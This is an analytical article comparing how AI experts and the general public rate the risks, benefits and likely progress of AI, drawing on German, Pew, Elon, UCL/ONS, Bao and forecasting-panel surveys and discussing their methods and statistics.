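Brauner and colleagues also asked whether experts and the public give risk a different weight when they judge AI as a whole. They averaged each person's ratings over his or her 15 scenarios and fitted an equation for each group that predicts value from risk and benefit:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

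If two experts give AI the same average benefit rating but one rates its risks 10 points higher on average, that expert is expected to value AI about 2 points less. For two members of the public, the difference is 3.6 points. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. The researchers conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does, and suggest greater familiarity with AI as one reason.

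These weights don't explain why experts view AI more favourably, though. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit ratings into the public's equation gives

−3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3 ≈ 0.2,

which is slightly more positive than the experts' actual value rating of −4.0. Putting the public's averages into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's actual −19.7. The experts' lighter weight on risk is offset by their lower starting point, −10.1. The whole gap in value comes from the two groups' different ratings of risk and benefit.

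In an appendix, the researchers averaged the experts' ratings of each scenario, did the same for the public's, and fitted the equations to each group's 71 averages. The difference in the weight the two groups gave to risk nearly vanished in this analysis too.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of risk, comparing people | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of risk, comparing scenarios | −0.483 | −0.504 |
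| Weight of benefit, comparing people | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Weight of benefit, comparing scenarios | 0.795 | 0.710 |

In the scenario analysis, the weights of risk for experts and the public differ by 0.021, about a third of the standard error of the difference. The appendix calls the two effects approximately equal but still concludes that risk influences experts less.

Comparing people shows whether those who see more risk in AI than their peers also value it less, while comparing scenarios shows whether a group places less value on the scenarios it considers riskier. Someone who dislikes AI may rate every scenario as risky, useless and bad. Such ratings strengthen the link between risk and value across people, but they do little to explain why the same group prefers one scenario to another.

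Other figures suggest that this habit is more common among the public. Across people, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts. Across scenarios, it was nearly the same for both groups, at −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts. Members of the public probably hold more consistent attitudes for or against AI as a whole than experts do. The study gives little reason to think that they penalise a particular danger more heavily. A regulator would need to know whether they do in order to estimate how much risk people will accept from a given use of AI.

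### The samples and the languages

The researchers recruited experts through their own academic networks and through the public email addresses of recent authors and conference presenters, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 who remained, 77 were from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. They had a median of five years' experience in AI and a median of five publications. More than half did not call themselves experts, with 11 saying they had basic knowledge and 51 that they were well informed.

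The public sample came from a commercial panel whose members received about one euro each, and it approximated the German population in age, gender, social status and region. Most of the experts were also German, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between a worldwide group and a single country's voters. But the experts were younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public, and older Germans in the companion paper saw more risk in AI. According to Petrova, the team surveyed people in early 2023, soon after generative language models had set off a surge of news coverage, so attitudes may have changed since.

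The experts answered in English and the public in German. Short statements can be read in different ways, and translation can change how people read them. To an AI researcher, "prefers certain groups of people" probably suggests the large literature on algorithms that discriminate by race or sex. A layperson might read the German version as a statement about a machine's likes and dislikes. The two groups ranked that scenario 28 places apart. The gap could come from different beliefs about discrimination, from different readings of a six-word sentence, or from chance, since only about 25 experts were given that scenario.

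## American adults and AI experts in the Pew and Elon surveys

In the German study, only about 25 experts rated each scenario. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults how concerned they were about a much shorter list of seven possible effects of AI. Everyone rated all seven, so the figures for each item are much more reliable. Pew published the results in April 2025. A smaller comparison by Elon University, from 2023, covers some of the same topics with a weaker expert sample.

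### Who answered Pew's questions

Pew recruits its public panel through random samples of home addresses. Over one week in August 2024, 91% of the panel members it approached responded. The response rate falls to 3% after counting people who were invited to the panel but never joined, or who later dropped out. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on age, education, race, party and other traits.

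Pew found its experts through 21 conferences, including NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and trade shows and meetings on ethics, finance and government. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), Pew had 8,377 names after removing people who lived abroad, and found email addresses for 7,933. The first 600 invitations drew very few responses, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and, after a test, offered a $25 gift card. In the end, 12% took part.

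Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession. The published margin of error of 3.1 percentage points accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in who replied. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities and 21% at private companies, and 40% were students.

### Seven concerns in two orders

Respondents chose one of five answers for each item, from "extremely concerned" to "not at all concerned". Pew shuffled the items for each person. The table adds together the percentages for the top two answers, taken from the full results for both groups in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). Totals may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

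| Concern | Public, extremely or very concerned | Experts, extremely or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% (1st) | 65% (2nd) |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% (2nd) | 59% (3rd) |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% (3rd) | 70% (1st) |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% (4th) | 52% (5th) |
| Less connection between people | 57% (5th) | 37% (6th) |
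| Job loss | 56% (6th) | 25% (7th) |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% (7th) | 55% (4th) |

The share who were highly concerned about job loss differed by 31 points between the public and the experts, the widest gap on the list. Yet job loss ranked similarly in both groups, sixth for the public and last for the experts. Bias ranked fourth for the experts and last for the public, even though 55% of each group were highly concerned about it.

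Spearman's rank correlation between the public's and experts' rankings is 0.68. With seven items, a random order would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in twenty. The public's last four concerns are within three points of one another, however, so their order is uncertain. Treating them as a four-way tie raises the correlation to 0.79. Counting only people who were extremely concerned gives 0.77 and puts job loss last in both groups, at 28% of the public and 7% of experts.

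On average, 63% of the public and 52% of experts were highly concerned about each item. Job loss and weaker human connection account for about two-thirds of that 11-point gap. For the other five items, the average gap is only 5 points. The two groups differed much more in general mood, with 51% of the public and 15% of experts feeling more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The public's figure has hardly changed since, with Pew Research Center (2026) reporting 52% in June 2026. Many experts evidently feel positive about AI overall but worry a great deal about impersonation and false information.

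Pew also asked both groups how AI would affect ten areas of American life over the next 20 years. Both were most pessimistic about elections, news and personal relationships. A larger share of experts than of the public expected a negative effect on elections (61% to 50%) and on the environment (38% to 25%).

The gaps between the public and experts on elections and the environment come largely from people who had no opinion. On elections, 23% of the public and 9% of experts answered "not sure", as did 30% of the public and 5% of experts on the environment. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap shrinks from 11 points to about 2 on elections and from 13 to about 4 on the environment.

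None of the seven concerns covers loss of control. The closest question was how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. About 35% of the public thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of experts, while 18% of the public and 46% of experts thought it unlikely. Experts were also less likely to expect AI that can think on its own (25%, compared with 40% of the public). These answers fit the earlier surveys, in which the public gave catastrophic scenarios a higher probability than experts did. But "major harm" could mean anything from a fatal car crash to extinction, and answers about likelihood can't be placed in a ranking of concerns. The seven concerns also leave out surveillance, except as one possible misuse of personal information.

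### Job loss, one occupation at a time

The public was much more pessimistic than experts when Pew Research Center asked about employment as a whole. Sixty-four per cent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. Among experts, 39% expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more, and 33% thought AI wouldn't make much difference.

Pew then asked the same question about ten occupations. It split each sample in two and gave each half five occupations, so roughly 500 experts and 2,700 members of the public answered each question. A difference between the groups has to be about 5 points or more to be distinguishable from sampling error.

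| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | Experts expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Average | 45% | 45% |

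On average, experts were as likely as the public to expect losses in an occupation on this list, yet they were 25 points less likely to expect losses overall. This is partly because more of the public had no opinion about particular occupations. Leaving out everyone who was unsure raises the average to 55% for the public and 48% for experts, a gap of 7 points. It also widens the gap on the question about all jobs to 33 points. Most of the disagreement about total employment must therefore have other causes, such as different beliefs about the occupations Pew left out or about the jobs that AI will create.

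The German results suggest that academics and the public differ most over whether AI will create new jobs. The academics were more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs, but also much more likely to expect it to create many. Someone who expects AI to eliminate two million jobs and create two million others should tell Pew that it won't make much difference to the total.

One of the 30 American experts whom Pew interviewed at length guessed that AI would create ten jobs for every thousand it eliminated, and expected truck-driving jobs to disappear within 10 to 20 years.

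Experts were clearly more pessimistic than the public about only two occupations, truck drivers and lawyers. Both groups ranked the other eight in the same order, except that factory workers and journalists tied among experts. The groups probably disagree about truck drivers because they disagree about how well AI can drive. When Pew Research Center asked whether AI could already drive someone from one place to another better than a professional, 51% of experts said yes, compared with 19% of the public.

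Respondents may take a single survey item on "job loss" to mean total employment, the decline of particular trades, or the risk to their own job, and the comparison between experts and the public depends on which they have in mind. The public is more pessimistic than the experts about total employment. The experts are more pessimistic about truck drivers, by 29 points, and the two groups do not differ on cashiers. A government deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment or to retrain truck drivers would therefore learn little from the finding that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were very concerned about "AI leading to job loss".

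Some people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but are not highly concerned about it. This was true of at least 14% of experts, since 39% expected fewer jobs and only 25% were highly concerned. They may think the losses will be small or gradual, or that people will be better off with less work. For the public, the equivalent minimum is 8%. Experts were also much more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs (73% compared with 23%).

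### Regulation and the experts' employers

Both the public and the experts were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI (58% and 56%) than that it would go too far (21% and 28%). Most of the rest were unsure. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more concerned about too little regulation. Pew finished both surveys before the November 2024 election, so the answers don't reflect the policies of the administration that followed.

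62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. The public's figure was 67% in a later Pew poll, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

Pew found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. This 21-point gap is well beyond the margin of error for the difference, which is about 7 or 8 points with roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts. The corresponding figures for government were closer, at 56% and 48%, and Pew treats them as similar.

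Among the public, 59% lacked confidence in companies, almost the same share as among university experts. Company experts were less likely to lack confidence, so whether experts as a whole seem to trust companies more than the public does depends on how many of each group are in the sample. In Pew's sample, 55% of experts lacked confidence. The share would be about 50% with equal numbers of university and company experts, and 39%, or 20 points below the public, with company experts alone.

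Other results depend much less on the mix of university and company experts. Among university experts, 45% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 54% of company experts and 11% of the public, so no mix of the two sectors would bring the experts' figure close to the public's. Pew broke down the seven specific concerns by gender, and women among the experts were more worried than men about several of them, but it did not publish a breakdown by sector. We therefore can't tell whether company and university experts would rank the concerns differently.

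### Elon University's comparison

In *A New Age of Enlightenment*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) of Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center paired a national poll with a survey of technology experts. In October 2023, Ipsos polled 1,021 American adults from a random-sample panel. At about the same time, the center asked experts around the world similar questions, and about 250 answered each one.

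Both groups judged whether AI's effect on 15 areas of life by 2040 would be more positive or more negative, and the experts judged ten more areas. The table lists the eight shared areas that worried the public most, with each group's rank among those eight. The last column is recalculated to leave out members of the public who were unsure or refused to answer.

| Area | Public expecting a mainly negative effect | Experts expecting a mainly negative effect | Public, excluding those with no answer |
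|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66% (1st) | 79% (1st) | 80% |
| Employment opportunities | 55% (2nd) | 43% (7th) | 69% |
| Politics and elections | 51% (3rd) | 67% (3rd) | 69% |
| Relationships with others | 46% (4th) | 46% (6th) | 59% |
| Basic human rights | 41% (5th) | 54% (4th) | 59% |
| Civility in society | 40% (6th) | 52% (5th) | 56% |
| Wealth inequality | 37% (7th) | 70% (2nd) | 54% |
| Physical and mental health | 35% (8th) | 32% (8th) | 47% |

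Privacy came first for both groups. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's published top eight for experts also included warfare, in fourth place at 61%, but the center did not ask the public about it. The rank correlation across all 15 shared areas is high, at 0.86, but much of the agreement comes from areas such as health care and the environment, which few people in either group expected AI to damage. For the eight areas in the table, the correlation is only 0.33, because the two groups' rankings differ by five places for both employment and wealth inequality.

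In the published percentages, the experts look more pessimistic than the public about most of these areas. But between 17% and 30% of the public answered "not sure", depending on the question, and the experts' results show no such option. If those answers are excluded, the public is at least as pessimistic as the experts about everything in the table except wealth inequality. This assumes that people who were unsure would have divided in the same way as everyone else. They might not have, so it is uncertain which group in this study is more pessimistic overall.

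The wording of the inequality item is another problem. Respondents were asked about AI's effect on "reducing wealth inequalities", so those who expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor had to choose "negative" for an item that sounded like a benefit. Among the public, 30% were unsure how to answer, the largest share for any item.

Employment ranked second of 15 concerns among the public in Elon's poll, while job loss ranked sixth of seven in Pew's, although the shares who were worried were almost the same, at 55% and 56% respectively. The difference in rank does not necessarily mean that public opinion about jobs changed between the polls, because the two lists divided the risks of AI differently. Pew's list had separate items for impersonation, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, all of which worried more people than job loss did. On Elon's list, only privacy worried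 more people than employment. In both studies, the experts were more worried about personal data or privacy than about human relationships, and more worried about relationships than about jobs.

In Elon's survey, as in Pew's, views of AI's effect on employment differed from views of its effect on how people work. The experts were quite pessimistic about employment opportunities, but 72% expected AI to improve people's day-to-day work tasks, compared with 31% of the public.

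### Why Elon's expert half carries less weight

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) calls its expert survey a "non-scientific canvassing". It invited 2,000 people, many of whom it knew from earlier studies, and encouraged them to pass the link to others. It had first identified some of them from predictions they made about the internet in the early 1990s. If all 251 people who answered the multiple-choice questions had come from the original list, the response rate would have been about 13%, close to Pew's. The surveys differ more in how they chose whom to invite. Another team could rebuild Pew's list from the programmes of the 21 conferences, but not the center's list, which depended on its own contacts and judgment.

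The people who answered were also a different kind of expert. Among those who gave their main area of interest, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 14% were futurists or consultants, and only 9% were technology developers or administrators. People who study society may well give more weight to inequality and politics than people who build AI systems do. About 38% of those who gave a location were outside North America, so differences from the American public may reflect nationality as well as expertise. Even a random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about 6 points, too wide to rank human rights, at 54%, above civility, at 52%.

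In the canvassing, only the experts were asked about catastrophe. Forty-eight per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI able to match people at any intellectual task could pose an existential risk at some point, and 46% thought it unlikely. The question had no deadline, and saying that AI "could pose" a risk is a much weaker claim than saying that extinction is likely.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center repeated the exercise in 2025 with a different list, asking experts how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035, including empathy, deep thinking and mental well-being. Its *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports that most of the 301 experts expected mainly negative change in nine of the traits. Six months later the center asked the public the same questions. Its *Public fears about the impact of AI systems on the essence* reports that American adults expected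 more harm than good for all 12.

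## AI researchers given the same list of harms as the British public

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers questions that the British public had already answered, whereas Pew and Elon wrote new questions for both of their groups. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report the answers of 4,260 researchers in about 90 countries. The researchers and the public picked out the same main harms but disagreed about whether the benefits of AI outweigh them.

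The lists of harms and benefits came from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency. ONS (2023) surveyed adults in Great Britain between July and October 2023, and the UCL team surveyed researchers in June and July 2024.

To find researchers, the UCL team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI categories of an online archive since 2020, and emailed a random selection of 99,516. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited. About three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

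Only 11% of the researchers who named a country worked in Britain, so the gap between researchers and the British public could partly reflect nationality. The team compared the British researchers with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue.

### The same top three harms

Respondents ticked every way they thought AI could have a negative impact. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the researchers' percentages, and ONS (2026) has more recent figures for the public.

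| Possible harm | Researchers, 2024 | Public, 2023 | Public, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news and information | 77% (1st) | 68% (2nd) | 81% (1st) |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% (2nd) | 72% (1st) | 77% (2nd) |
| Cybercrime | 59% (3rd) | 60% (3rd) | 63% (3rd) |

The list had at least seven items, and two groups picking at random from seven would choose the same top three once in 35 times. In 2023 the public ranked personal data first, while the researchers ranked false information first. By 2026 the public's order matched the researchers', but the public's top two were only four percentage points apart in both years.

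The rankings diverged at fourth place, where researchers put reduced social interaction (47%) and the public put worse customer service. These concerns may partly overlap, since someone who can no longer reach a person at their bank could reasonably choose either.

Job loss was further down the public's list, partly because ONS asked about negative effects on "your life" and retired people don't have a job to lose. In June 2026, 49% of adults aged 30 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over. But 49% is still well below the share of all adults who ticked cybercrime, so job loss would probably have missed the top three among people of working age too.

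The UCL team changed the wording to "people's lives", so a researcher with a secure job could tick job loss as a harm to others. If the team kept the ONS item on jobs, it was not among the four harms researchers ticked most, so at most 47% of them ticked it.

Ticks also don't show how bad people think a harm would be. A researcher who thinks fake news is a nuisance and a voter who thinks it will end democracy each add one tick. So the two groups might disagree about how severe these harms are, even though similar numbers ticked them.

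### Where the disagreement over benefits comes from

Of the researchers the UCL team surveyed, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said it has more risks. Among the British public in 2023, 14% said more benefits, 43% said about equal, 28% said more risks, and 16% didn't know.

People can rank the harms of AI in the same order and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh them, because ranking harms doesn't require judging benefits. Suppose a computer scientist and a retired bus driver both tick false information, data misuse and cybercrime as harms. The scientist also ticks better schooling, better healthcare and easier work as benefits, while the bus driver ticks no benefits. The scientist is likely to think AI worthwhile, and the bus driver isn't.

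On average, 67% of AI researchers and 67% of the British public ticked each of the top three harms. The two groups' answers about benefits were very different.

| Possible benefit | Researchers, 2024 | Public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better access to education | 75% | 25% |
| Easier work | 72% | 28% of those in work |
| Better access to healthcare | 57% | 31% |
| No positive impact | Under 1% | 36% |

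The change in wording from "your life" to "people's lives" exaggerates this contrast. A retired person may expect AI to help schoolchildren but have no reason to tick education as a benefit to their own life. In the ONS survey, 57% of people aged 70 and over saw no positive impact on their lives, while 44% of those aged 16 to 29 expected better access to learning. But the wording can't explain the whole contrast, because the gap is also large on the ONS question about the overall balance, which didn't mention the respondent's own life.

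The gap in survey dates does not explain the difference between researchers and the public either. ONS found that 25% of the public saw more risks than benefits in August 2024, soon after the UCL survey closed. That share rose to 38% by June 2026. The researchers' 9% dates from 2024, so it is unclear whether their opinion has moved the same way.

Among AI researchers, 47% of those at universities and 43% of those in industry thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images. In an earlier poll, 37% of the British public agreed, but 25% didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. The groups are closer when the undecided are left out, with roughly half of each in favour of requiring permission.

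### The one thing that worries researchers most

The UCL team also asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. It received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
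| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

"Alignment" here means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The table leaves out some categories of similar size, and existential risk came sixteenth overall.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, AI is a powerful tool whose dangers, like those of earlier technologies, come mostly from how people use it rather than from a future superintelligence. About a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI. The answers about hype and public misunderstanding also fit this view, since many of those researchers worried that people think AI is cleverer than it is.

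But, as with Pew's free-text question about AI's risks, a low share doesn't mean that few people take a risk seriously. Only 8.8% of the free-text answers named misinformation, although 77% of researchers had ticked it as a harm. For privacy and personal data, the figures were 4.0% and 65%. The 3.4% for existential risk could likewise understate how many researchers take it seriously.

The ranking also depends on how the coders defined the categories. They counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but counted a worry about trusting AI with important decisions before knowing that it shares our interests as alignment and control. Merged, the two categories would total up to 7.4% and rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment would raise the total to as much as 12%, more than malicious use.

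The misuse categories could also be merged, and would still be larger, but they don't all describe everyday dangers. Malicious use, for example, would presumably include a researcher's fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic. Karanam, who did most of the coding, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they had in mind. Karanam also writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people were worried about control or alignment.

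Other answers in the survey fit the normal-technology reading less well. When asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 51% of the researchers agreed and 24% disagreed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the questionnaire gave no definition or date, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some researchers may therefore leave extinction out of their answers because they expect advanced AI to turn out well, rather than because they expect it never to arrive.

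The public did not get the free-text question, so these figures can't show whether the two groups rank existential risk differently.

### Free text against probabilities

A survey from October 2023 gives a very different impression of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the chances of various outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

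Both sets of results could be accurate, because the UCL survey measures what comes to mind first, while Grace's team measured how probable people think an event is when asked about it. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of widespread misinformation at 95%, and name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. Another might think extinction is the most serious risk but write about biased software because they feel unable to do anything about extinction.

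O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability questions. They argue that the survey treated researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future, hid their uncertainty behind numbers, and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. The complaint about numbers has some merit, because a respondent who has never thought about extinction must still enter a figure, and may choose 5% or 10% for little more reason than that they can't rule it out.

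Members of Grace's team defended the approach by arguing that researchers' knowledge of the technology and its progress "puts them in a good position to make educated guesses", as quoted by Gizmodo. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that they took significant steps to reduce bias and to test whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part. Karanam responds to the first point that researchers' views are valuable for what they reveal about the people steering AI, not as predictions.

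The remaining disagreement between the two teams is mostly about what a survey of researchers is for. A government that wants to know which problems researchers would raise unprompted should look at the UCL answers. But a government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely catastrophe needs to know how likely researchers think it is. The 3.4% figure is the share of answers that mentioned the subject, not an estimate of its probability, though someone skimming the headline could easily mistake it for one.

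The probabilities are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the normal-technology reading, in which researchers regard catastrophe as science fiction. They are compatible with a weaker form, in which most researchers are concerned with more immediate problems. The survey by Gruetzemacher's team also suggests this, since the machine learning authors it surveyed thought existential risks less likely than other risks but more harmful.

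### Scientists who see high risks and high benefits

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the US public into groups by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. This distinguishes people who may give the same answer when asked about the overall balance. Someone who expects AI to do both enormous good and enormous damage may say that the risks and benefits are equal, and so may someone who expects little of either.

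They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. O'Donovan and colleagues give the published results:

| Group | What its members see in AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risk, high benefit | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Middling levels of both | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | Low risk, high benefit | 20.6% | 4.4% |
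| Sceptical | High risk, low benefit | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low risk, low benefit | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Taken together, the ambivalent and sceptical groups show that 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. But about four in five of those scientists also saw high benefits, compared with fewer than half of those members of the public.

The exact shares depend on the analysis. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), an earlier dissertation, used the same survey of scientists and a related method, latent class analysis. Bao classed 41% of scientists and 29% of the public as ambivalent, a gap of 12 points rather than 20. Bao sorted the two samples separately, so a label may not mean the same thing in both. Bao still found the same underlying pattern, with 62% of each group seeing high risks.

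The dissertation also gives average ratings for each item. Scientists and the public rated how likely AI was to have ten effects, five good and five bad, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain).

| How likely AI is to … | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| give some people too much power | 5.2 (1st) | 5.1 (tied 1st) |
| displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 (2nd) | 5.1 (tied 1st) |
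| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 (3rd) | 4.6 (3rd) |
| worsen inequalities in society | 4.5 (4th) | 4.3 (4th) |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 (5th) | 4.1 (5th) |
| Average of the five risks | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Average of the five benefits | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Scientists and the public ranked the risks in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and gave them almost the same average rating, but their ratings of the benefits differed by nearly a full point. The largest gap was over whether AI would strengthen the US economy, which scientists rated 5.2 and the public 3.7. The pattern was the same in the British comparison, which used a different list and a different public, and in which people ticked items instead of rating them.

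Job displacement ranks near the top of Bao's list, while job loss came sixth and seventh out of seven in Pew's. Bao asked how likely the effect was, whereas Pew asked how concerned people were. Bao's list also did not include false information, cybercrime or misuse of personal data, the harms that most often outrank job loss elsewhere.

Both samples predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The scientists, all based in the United States, answered in March and April 2022. The dissertation's figures for the public come from *Whose AI?*, in which Bao, Krause and colleagues analysed a national survey of 2,700 adults carried out in February and March 2020. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect the two years between the surveys. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported that US adults still perceived both risks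 and benefits.

Scientists who saw high benefits in AI still tended to find the existing rules insufficient. Asked whether regulation of AI applications was sufficient, on a scale from 1 to 5, the dissertation's ambivalent scientists gave an average of 2.2, compared with 2.6 for the positive scientists, who saw high benefits and low risks, and 1.9 for the sceptics. The ambivalent scientists were about as optimistic as the positive ones about what AI could achieve, but less willing to put rapid progress ahead of protecting society from unknown risks.

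## Forecasts of the same AI events by experts and the public

Bao asked scientists and the public to rate the likelihood of AI's effects on a seven-point scale, where a 5 might mean a 60% chance to one person and an 85% chance to another. Other researchers have asked both groups for numerical forecasts, such as the probability of an event or the share of working hours in which people will use AI. The surveys described so far suggest that experts expect faster change, while the public expects less change and more harm. The forecasts also suggest that experts expect faster change than the public, but the evidence that the public expects more harm is mixed.

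### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest set of forecasts of the same AI events by experts and the public comes from a three-year survey project, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute studies how well people predict events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys and the 339 experts who joined. The experts were widely cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, so the panel includes both people who build AI and people who study its effects on society. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's list took part.

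The institute put the same questions to about 1,400 members of the US public and to about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Many of the public respondents had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. Weighting can make such a sample match the population on age or education, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

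Respondents saw past figures for each question and exact rules for deciding the outcome, and the institute tied their pay to their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median member of the public spent 29. Pew aims for 10 to 15 minutes.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
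| Adults using AI for companionship every day in 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as the printing press | 32% | 22% |

The figures are medians, except in the last row, which shows averages. The public's figures for ride-hailing and companionship come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI by a Stanford University institute.

The same review's highlights wrongly give the experts' forecast for 2030 as 80% of US work hours. Its main text gives 18%, as do Murphy and colleagues. The error makes the experts' forecast eight times the public's, when it is less than twice as high. The main text also describes the experts' forecast as rising from 18% in 2027 to 18% in 2030, so the 2027 figure is probably wrong too.

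Forecasts by experts and the public overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert expects faster progress in about 58% of such pairs.

Stanford HAI reports that experts and the public agreed on only 9% of the forecasts about AI capabilities, and that the public expected slower progress in 71% of the rest. The public therefore expected faster progress in about a quarter of all these forecasts. For example, the public gave a higher chance than the experts did that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2030.

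The gap is wider for some technical milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2037.

None of these forecasts measures risk directly. An economist may expect AI to assist 18% of work hours and think this will make workers better off, while a cashier may expect only 10% and think this is the start of mass unemployment.

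### Anthropic's staff and American adults

The gap is much larger when the experts work for a leading AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

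The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, since they largely agreed about what it could already do. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes a question in which respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

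The public sample contained 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population. The 1,334 staff came from all departments, and their answers were unweighted. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. Staff could only skip a question. If the undecided share for the Nobel question was within that range, between 31% and 34% of all adults surveyed expected such a discovery by 2030. When the polling company repeated the question in September, 44% of those with an opinion expected the discovery, up from 39%.

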